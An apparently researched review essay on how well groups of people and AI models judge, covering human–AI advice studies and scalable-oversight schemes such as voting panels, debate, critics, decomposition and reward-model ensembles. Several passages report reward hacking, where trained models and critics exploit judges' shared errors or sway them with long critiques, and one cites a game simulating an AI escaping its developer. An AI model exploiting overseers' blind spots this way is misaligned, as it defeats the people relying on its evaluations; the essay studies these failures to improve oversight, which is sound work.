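Credit for the main idea is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started from a promising method, their success is weaker evidence that a large group can find one on its own.

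Much smaller efforts have also solved open problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, far too little for a group of 10,000 agents. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Trying thousands of problems once each is another way to benefit from a checker, because the failures can be thrown away, but it does not help someone who needs the answer to one particular problem.

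In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom point out that announcements of AI results often leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the failures. They chose 68 open problems in advance, required Lean proofs and gave each of five AI models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The same design could test groups by giving one agent, a group of ten and a group of a thousand the same total budget on the same problems, then counting the proofs that Lean accepts.

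## Groups that mix people and AI models

AI models share many of their mistakes, so a person may be a better partner for a model than a second model. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people and image-recognition programs identify animals and objects in noisy photographs. When the researchers controlled for the correct answer, the judgments of two people or two programs had a correlation of about 0.7, compared with only about 0.4 for a person and a program.

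Making different mistakes isn't enough. When the person and the model disagree, somebody or something still has to pick the right answer.

### What it takes to beat both sides

Suppose a person and a model answer the same questions, and the pair must choose one of their two answers each time. The choice affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. Let P be the share of questions on which only the person is right, and M the share on which only the model is. Always following the model gives the right answer in M/(P + M) of these cases, so the pair must choose correctly more often than that to beat the model, and in more than P/(P + M) of them to beat the person.

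Here is what that means for a person who is right 70% of the time:

| Model's accuracy | Mistakes | Only the person right | Only the model right | Correct choices needed to beat both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Independent | 21% | 21% | over 50% |
| 80% | Independent | 14% | 24% | over 63% |
| 80% | Person shares nine in ten of the model's mistakes | 2% | 12% | over 86% |
| 90% | Independent | 7% | 27% | over 79% |
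| 99% | Independent | 0.7% | 29.7% | over 98% |

The third column is also the most the pair could gain over the model. A mixed pair has the best chance when its members are close in accuracy and wrong on different questions. If one member is much more accurate, the other has to be right on many of the questions the stronger one gets wrong, and the pair has to notice when that happens.

### When a person decides after seeing advice

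*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, where a positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
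| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 |

The first result is a weak group advantage, which is easy to get when the AI is stronger because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, people could get it by always following the AI's advice. The combinations had no strong advantage on average. Choosing the better side in hindsight slightly favours that side, but the effect should be small with only two contenders. The gain for creative tasks rests on 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically clear.

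In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly evidence about how well people use advice. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from a single study that used the same design for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
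| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people and the AI made mistakes on the hotel reviews independently, exactly one of them would have been right on about 48% of the reviews. The AI would have been right in 69% of those cases, but the final score implies that people chose correctly in only about 60%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, since somebody who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little to go on when the AI disagrees. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

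#### Too much trust and too little

People can over-rely on an AI by accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, counted both mistakes in seven medical studies. Doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in five of the studies) and then made a final decision.

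| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The combination beat both sides in the three studies where doctors were slightly better than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI was better. This is the same pattern as in the meta-analysis. (The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from a study with only 12 images.)

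In these four studies taken together, doctors lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. Doctors who started out wrong kept their wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI was right, while those who started out right gave up their answer only 14% of the time when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, call the four failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that strong AI can make people too reliant on it to correct its errors, but their counts are evidence against that explanation.

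Over-reliance is more evident in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), by Shi, Christ and colleagues. They paid 416 people recruited online to answer questions on topics such as factual claims, deception and unsafe plans. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong, panels of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when their members had first seen three answers suggested by Claude. On questions that Claude got right, the suggestions raised the panels' accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

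One likely reason for the difference is that the doctors committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while the online raters saw the suggestions before they answered. Asking people to answer first may protect their independent judgment but also make them stubborn. The two groups differed in many other ways, though, and Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't establish cause and effect.

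Advice from a language model can still work well. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on managing stock in which people who saw a model's recommendations averaged 0.534 on the study's performance measure. That was about 10% higher than the average of 0.484 for whichever did better alone, the people or the model.

### When a formula combines separate answers

Researchers can collect answers from people and models separately and combine them by rule, instead of asking a person to weigh the AI's advice. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,133 written cases from Human Dx, the platform that supplied the pooled diagnoses described earlier. Doctors had submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses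 for every case.

The researchers first used software to match different names for the same disease. They then gave each diagnosis points for its rank, as in the earlier study by Barnett and colleagues, and multiplied the points by a weight for its source. Each model had its own weight, but all the doctors shared one because many had solved only a few cases. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, so that fitting the weights to known answers couldn't inflate the results.

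| Source | Right diagnosis listed |
|---|---|
| One doctor, on average | 51% |
| One model | 46% to 66% |
| Five doctors pooled | 78% |
| Five doctors pooled with the best model | between 78% and about 85% |

The last range follows from the other results. Adding a model to a group of doctors improved the group's accuracy, so the mixed group must have scored above 78%. It can't have scored above about 85%, because in roughly 15% of cases neither the doctors' pooled list nor the best model's list contained the right diagnosis.

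Mixed groups beat single doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models. Replacing one doctor in a group with either of the two best models also improved the group, so the gain did not come simply from adding another opinion. However, these comparisons use average doctors, so the study doesn't show that a mixed group beats the best doctor.

The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model missed the right diagnosis, a single doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model, and a group of five doctors listed it 55% to 65% of the time. When two models were both wrong, they named the same disease more often than a wrong model and a wrong doctor did, so wrong answers were more scattered in mixed groups.

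This method avoids some of the problems with advice. The doctors never saw the models' answers, so they couldn't copy the models' mistakes or stubbornly reject good answers. The formula also gave more weight to sources that had been more accurate. But it needed past cases with known answers, and a doctor had to diagnose every case from scratch.

Comparing this study with the meta-analysis doesn't cleanly test formulas against human decisions, because most of the earlier experiments asked people to choose among a few options, which limits how much wrong answers can differ, and many tested one person with one AI. Zöller and colleagues note that their cases were written for teaching and may exaggerate the benefit in real clinics. Several of the researchers have financial or professional ties to Human Dx.

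A formula for combining answers can also use each member's confidence. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025), Yáñez, Luo and colleagues asked neuroscientists and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 which of two summaries of a study gave the real results. Their formula multiplied each member's answer by the member's confidence and by a weight learned from other questions. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than people. When the researchers left confidence out of the formula, adding a person no longer reliably helped.

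Yáñez and colleagues chose models that were only a little better than people, because they expected a much stronger partner to reduce the benefit. Zöller and colleagues had already found that doctors added the least to the best model.

### As the gap in ability widens

Steyvers and colleagues' mathematical model shows how quickly the benefit can shrink. Let p and m be the sensitivities of the person and the AI, meaning how well each distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and let r be the correlation between their judgments. If a formula combines them in the best possible way, the pair's sensitivity is:

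√((p² + m² − 2rpm)/(1 − r²))

When r = 0, this is the same as the last of the four models of visual judgment described earlier, in which two people share everything they saw. In the table, the AI's sensitivity is set to 1.

| Person's sensitivity | Pair's sensitivity if r = 0 | Pair's sensitivity if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.22 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

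The person adds nothing when the ratio of their sensitivity to the AI's (p/m) equals the correlation r. At a correlation of 0.4, about what Steyvers and colleagues measured, someone with 40% of the AI's sensitivity doesn't help even when a formula combines their judgments perfectly. Below that ratio, the formula can gain a little, but only by giving the person's judgment a negative weight. At lower correlations, a person can be less sensitive and still be useful.

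Two 2026 studies that shared some researchers tested formulas with newer models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which was far more accurate than the people in the study. Shi and colleagues chose a different set of questions, on which people and Claude Sonnet were almost equally accurate.

| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
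|---|---|---|
| People's vote | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| Only the people right | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Score if the pair always chose correctly | about 78% | 78.0% |
| Correct choices needed to beat both | over 76% | over 55% |
| Actual gain over the better side | +0.4 points | −0.3 points on average |

With the wider gap, people could correct fewer of the model's mistakes, and the formula had to be much better at spotting them. The best formula in Xu and colleagues' study used the model's answer for more than 90% of the questions, and its gain of 0.4 points was far too small to distinguish from chance.

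The narrower gap left more room for improvement, but Shi and colleagues' formulas still produced no gain on average. Their average of −0.3 points covers 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing, and counts only the rule that scored best on the test for each combination. Similar accuracy and different mistakes are therefore not enough without some way to tell which side to trust. The formulas relied on confidence, which was a poor guide. A randomly chosen right answer from Claude had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than guessing on questions about deception.

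Both studies also left out material that would have made the human contribution look smaller. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI was less than 70% accurate. Xu and colleagues dropped a set of factual questions from their combined results because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly, compared with 81.7% for the people's vote. Even perfect choices could have added only 1.7 points on those questions. The people in both studies were not specialists, though, and experts might have corrected more.

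*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, analyses what happens when people treat AI advice as new evidence although it partly repeats what they already know. A doctor who starts at even odds might put the probability of a disease at 80% after seeing a test result. If an AI that has seen only that result also gives 80%, the doctor might count the evidence twice and arrive at 94%.

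If the overlap is moderate, weak AI advice can make the doctor perform worse, somewhat better AI can make the combination outperform both the doctor and the AI, and very good AI does better alone. If the overlap is large, the combination never outperforms both. Amin and colleagues show that in their model, however small the overlap, the AI eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

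That conclusion depends on people always making this error. A person who used advice perfectly could never do worse than the AI, because they could always follow it. They could do better if they had relevant information that the AI lacked, such as what a patient said during an examination. Dividing the work so that the person and the AI each do only what they do better might have the same benefit, but Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that had tried this. The average gain in those experiments, 0.22 standard deviations, could easily be due to chance.

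## Oversight by many people or many AI models

When a model is far more accurate than the person working with it, a formula that combines their answers can simply ignore the person. That won't do for oversight, where the weaker party's job is to notice when the stronger one is wrong. Researchers have therefore proposed using many limited overseers, who may be people, AI models or both. There are four main ways to organise them:

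| Scheme | What the overseers do | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Judge the same work separately, then vote | Independent errors |
| Debate | Judge an argument between two models that defend opposite answers | Flaws that a debater can demonstrate |
| Critics | Check the flaws that another model says it has found | Demonstrable flaws, and a critic that finds more of them than the judge would |
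| Decomposition | Each check one small part of the work | Work that divides so that every flaw is visible in some part |

### Nine overseers and a blind spot

Suppose nine overseers each read a piece of work separately. Each misses a serious flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to sound work 5% of the time, and a single objection stops the work. If their mistakes are independent, all nine miss a serious flaw about twice in 100,000 cases (0.3⁹).

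Now suppose that none of the nine overseers can detect 5% of flaws. Each overseer still misses 30% of flaws overall, but the panel misses at least 5%, about 2,500 times as many as before. The correlation between two overseers' misses is only about 0.12, which gives the panel 4.5 effective votes, roughly twice as many as Kohli's nine AI judges had. A panel can therefore have a fairly high effective number of votes and still have a serious blind spot. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work showing that how often a whole group fails at once can't be determined from correlations between pairs of models.

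Letting any single overseer stop the work also has a price. The chance that at least one of nine independent overseers objects to sound work is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. Requiring more objections lowers it:

| Objections needed to stop the work | Flaws missed if errors are independent | Flaws missed with the blind spot | Sound work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 5.0% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 5.0% | 7% |
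| 3 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 (a majority) | 9.9% | 10.7% | 0.003% |

Requiring three objections instead of one means missing about 200 times as many flaws if the overseers are independent, but it makes almost no difference with the blind spot, because nearly all the missed flaws are ones no overseer can see. The three-objection rule also wastes much less effort. If one piece of work in 100 is flawed, the one-objection rule stops nearly 40 sound pieces for every flawed one it catches, while the three-objection rule stops fewer than one.

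### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Suppose a model defends a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge with time to check one step will almost certainly miss the error, but an opposing model can point to it, so the judge has to check only that step. This works if the opponent can find the error and the judge can recognise it when shown it, much as "truth wins" requires in human groups.

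In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge asks questions. The table shows how often judges chose correctly between two answers.

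| Help given to the judge | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. This supports the idea that the truth is easier to defend when someone argues against you. But the debaters had read the story and the judges had not, so some of the gain probably came from the quotations.

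Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. In most of them, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, although consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When only the debaters could read a text, debate also beat unaided judges, but judges who were given the text did better still. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters' only advantage was ability, debate helped weaker judges slightly or not at all.

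Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested groups of judges, which neither of those experiments did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* involved 507 people and several AI models. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Among people judging alone, debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 50%.

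After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the individual answers that went into them, so voting added only about one point. Weighting votes by confidence added about four, but with roughly 70 groups, neither gain is distinguishable from chance. Carro and colleagues count the rise in majority-vote accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it among the largest gains from any method with several judges, but that comparison mostly measures the effect of the debate. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards did no better than before their discussion.

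For the AI panels, the researchers wrote a true or false belief into each judge's instructions, so that half the panels began with a wrong majority. Debate followed by a vote did not significantly improve accuracy, and seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Telling a model to believe something is a crude substitute for a real misconception, so these results may not apply to ordinary panels. The way judges changed their answers during discussion was more informative. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges who were alone or outnumbered in holding the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer corrected it 8.6% of the time. The reverse was true in panels of seven varied models, where judges gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to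 64.3%.

Human judges may also share weaknesses that a larger panel would not remove. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments using techniques such as adding length or jargon, without changing the facts. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No technique had a clear effect by itself. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical long-winded argument may have less effect.

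An effect of that size matters more for a panel than for one judge. If nine independent judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 62% of the time. If the same style of argument lowers each judge's accuracy by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority's accuracy falls by 21 points, to 41%.

### Critics

A critic looks for flaws in another model's work and leaves the decision to a judge. It gives a reason that somebody can check, unlike an overseer who only votes "no". Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's defence.

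The critic helped in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. The judge's score, which gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, rose by 7 to 16 points, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the programming tests, adding a second defender of the answer did not produce the same gain, so the benefit there did not come simply from more text. Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who also saw the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so the benefit did not come from prolonged argument either.

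In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also did less of their own checking when they had a critic. In one pairing, judges without a critic worked through the problem themselves in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, they did so in 16% to 31%, and mostly summarised the critique instead. The three pairings that benefited were also the most capable, and there were only five pairings, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

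Using several critics raises the chance that one finds a flaw, but it also raises the chance that one objects to sound work, as with the nine overseers. More critics therefore help only if the judge can dismiss bad objections. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported some problems that did not exist.

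### Dividing the work

Decomposition splits a task into parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. One person or model might check a single step of a proof or a single function in a program, while others combine the conclusions. The research organisation Ought studied whether people could work like this. In one of its experiments, programmers solved puzzles in relay, each working for ten minutes before passing the code and notes to somebody new.

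*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested oversight on short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants still exposed some invalid arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

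Small error rates add up when work has many parts. If an argument has 20 sound steps and each checker wrongly rejects a step 5% of the time, the whole argument passes only 36% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three independent people on each step raises that to 86%, but this requires 60 judgments and doesn't help when a step misleads everyone. Checkers who each see only one part can also miss flaws in how the parts fit together. For example, two functions may each be correct but make incompatible assumptions about their inputs.

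In a related approach, models divide up a disagreement instead of the whole task. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models together reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a judge can verify. The paper reports that this helps more than debate when the judge is much weaker than the models. That is plausible, since a judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check one calculation it depends on. But the two models have to cooperate honestly and identify a point that settles the question.

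### How the gap in ability matters

Overseers must eventually deal with systems more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a weaker model's success at overseeing a stronger one depends on the capability gap between them. It measured that gap using ratings based on which model's answers users prefer. With a gap of 400 points, users would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about 10 times out of 11.

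The researchers had pairs of models play four games in which one side tried to catch or correctly judge the other. They estimated how likely oversight was to succeed across a 400-point gap, allowing for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still.

| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players talk and vote to find a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
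| Finding a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI system to escape its developer | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Mafia comes closest to a panel, because five villagers try to identify one opponent, but its estimated success rate is still low. A chain works only if every link works, so a chain of three independent links that each work 90% of the time works only 73% of the time.

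More encouragingly, on one set of debate questions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Improving the judge could therefore help even as the debaters improve. These estimates come from simple games between models prompted to play a role. The experiment did not vary the number of overseers, so it can't show how many extra overseers, if any, would make up for a gap in ability.

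### Training against a panel

Developers often train AI models to produce work that judges score highly, so the models change in response to the judgments, unlike the ox in Galton's contest, whose weight did not depend on the visitors' guesses. Training reinforces whatever the judges reward, including work they wrongly think is good. When scores rise because a model has learned to exploit the judges' errors, researchers call it reward hacking.

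A simpler kind of selection shows why a panel offers limited protection. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. The answers' real quality has a standard deviation of 1, and so does each judge's error. Any two judges' errors about the same answer have a correlation of 0.4, and everything follows a bell curve. On average, the chosen answer would look like this:

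| Judges | Score above average | Real quality above average | Overrating from individual errors | Overrating from shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 3.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 1.1 |

Using nine judges removes most of the overrating caused by errors individual judges make. Overrating caused by errors the judges share rises slightly, because those errors now have more influence on which answer wins. Using more than nine judges brings almost no further improvement.

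The chosen answer in this example is still much better than average. Training can produce worse results because it optimizes for the judges' scores much more strongly than choosing among 1,000 answers does. If answers that all the judges overrate are easier to learn than answers that are really better, quality can fall while scores keep rising.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* explains that disagreement among judges comes from their individual errors, so it does not reveal errors they all share. Some shared errors cannot be exploited, though. If all the judges are too generous about every answer to a particular question, the ranking of those answers stays the same.

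### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model learns from people's preferences to score another model's answers, and developers can average the scores of several reward models, called an "ensemble". In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. They trained five base models from different random starting points, then turned each into five reward models using different random settings. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on two of the tasks, two reward models with different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

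That disagreement is useful in an ensemble. Ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single reward models, and those whose members had different base models worked best. But ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, because all the reward models in the ensemble gave high scores to similar kinds of summaries.

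*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce reward hacking if their members are unbiased. It also points out that members often come from the same base model and so may share errors that averaging can't remove.

Judges from different companies can share errors too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would call the model's answer correct. When the model evaluated its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed as training continued, while the reward kept rising. Averaging the judgments of four evaluators from different model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. Giving the evaluator the true answer to 1% of the questions largely prevented the collapse.

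Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harder mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They averaged eight verdicts from the judge on each answer, but averaging can't remove the judge's consistent mistakes. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When they trained a critic alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

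What happened after the peaks matters more than the two-point difference between them. A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't need to stop at the right moment is valuable. But the method worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critiques. The critic is also being trained, and it can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a limit, it learned to win with long critiques that swayed the judge.

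### Finding shared errors

Two overseers may agree because they are both right or because they have made the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the possible causes of false agreement. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is:

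p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Here is how they compare for two equally accurate models:

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Cutting each model's error rate by five points helps more here than cutting the correlation by 0.1. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in tests of 15 open-weight models on five datasets. With one method of reading the models' judgments, choosing two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose slightly.

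These methods used "probes", simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. One type of probe lowered false agreement to 9.1%, from 13.3% with the models' own yes-or-no answers. The drop came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

The formula requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that does not. It presents each model with two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models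 agreed on was false, and the check gave lower bounds of 2% to 11%.

Finding the particular claims on which two models share an error is harder. A detector trained on the models' internal activity ranked a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% of the time on new kinds. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Using both models' activity was no better than using that of the more informative model alone. A probe trained only to recognise true claims did better than the detector, so the most reliable way to find what weak overseers miss may be to use a better overseer.

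Developers can also test a panel with work that contains known flaws. If a panel catches all 59 flaws in a random sample, it probably misses no more than 5% of flaws of that kind, since a panel with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. The result may not hold for work from a model trained against the panel, because the flaws that remain after training tend to be the ones the panel doesn't notice.

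### Whether checking stays easier than producing

The main reason for optimism is that people can often check work they could not have produced. Few people could find the factors of a very large number, but anyone with a calculator can confirm them by multiplying. If important work is also easier to check than to produce, overseers could supervise systems well beyond their own ability, and a group would need only one member or critic to find each flaw.

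Elasky and colleagues' results provide some support. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. But a checker that approved every answer would have been right about 60% to 74% of the time. The comparison therefore shows that the models could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but not that checking was easier than solving. Programs and logic puzzles also have definite right answers, unlike a research plan or a policy recommendation.

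A capable critic can also recognize that an answer is wrong and still be unable to show this to the overseer. In a further experiment in the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train critics. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but made slow progress when the goal was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critics to learn from it.

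The other hope is that developers can build overseers that fail in different ways. Using different base models made reward ensembles more robust, and discussion helped panels of varied models but not panels of copies of one model. The research on mixed groups also found that people and models make fairly different mistakes. But Rentschler and Roberts's four evaluators failed together even though they came from different model families. Giving overseers different evidence may be more effective than giving the same evidence to different models. For example, someone who runs a program can find a fault that everyone who only read the code missed.
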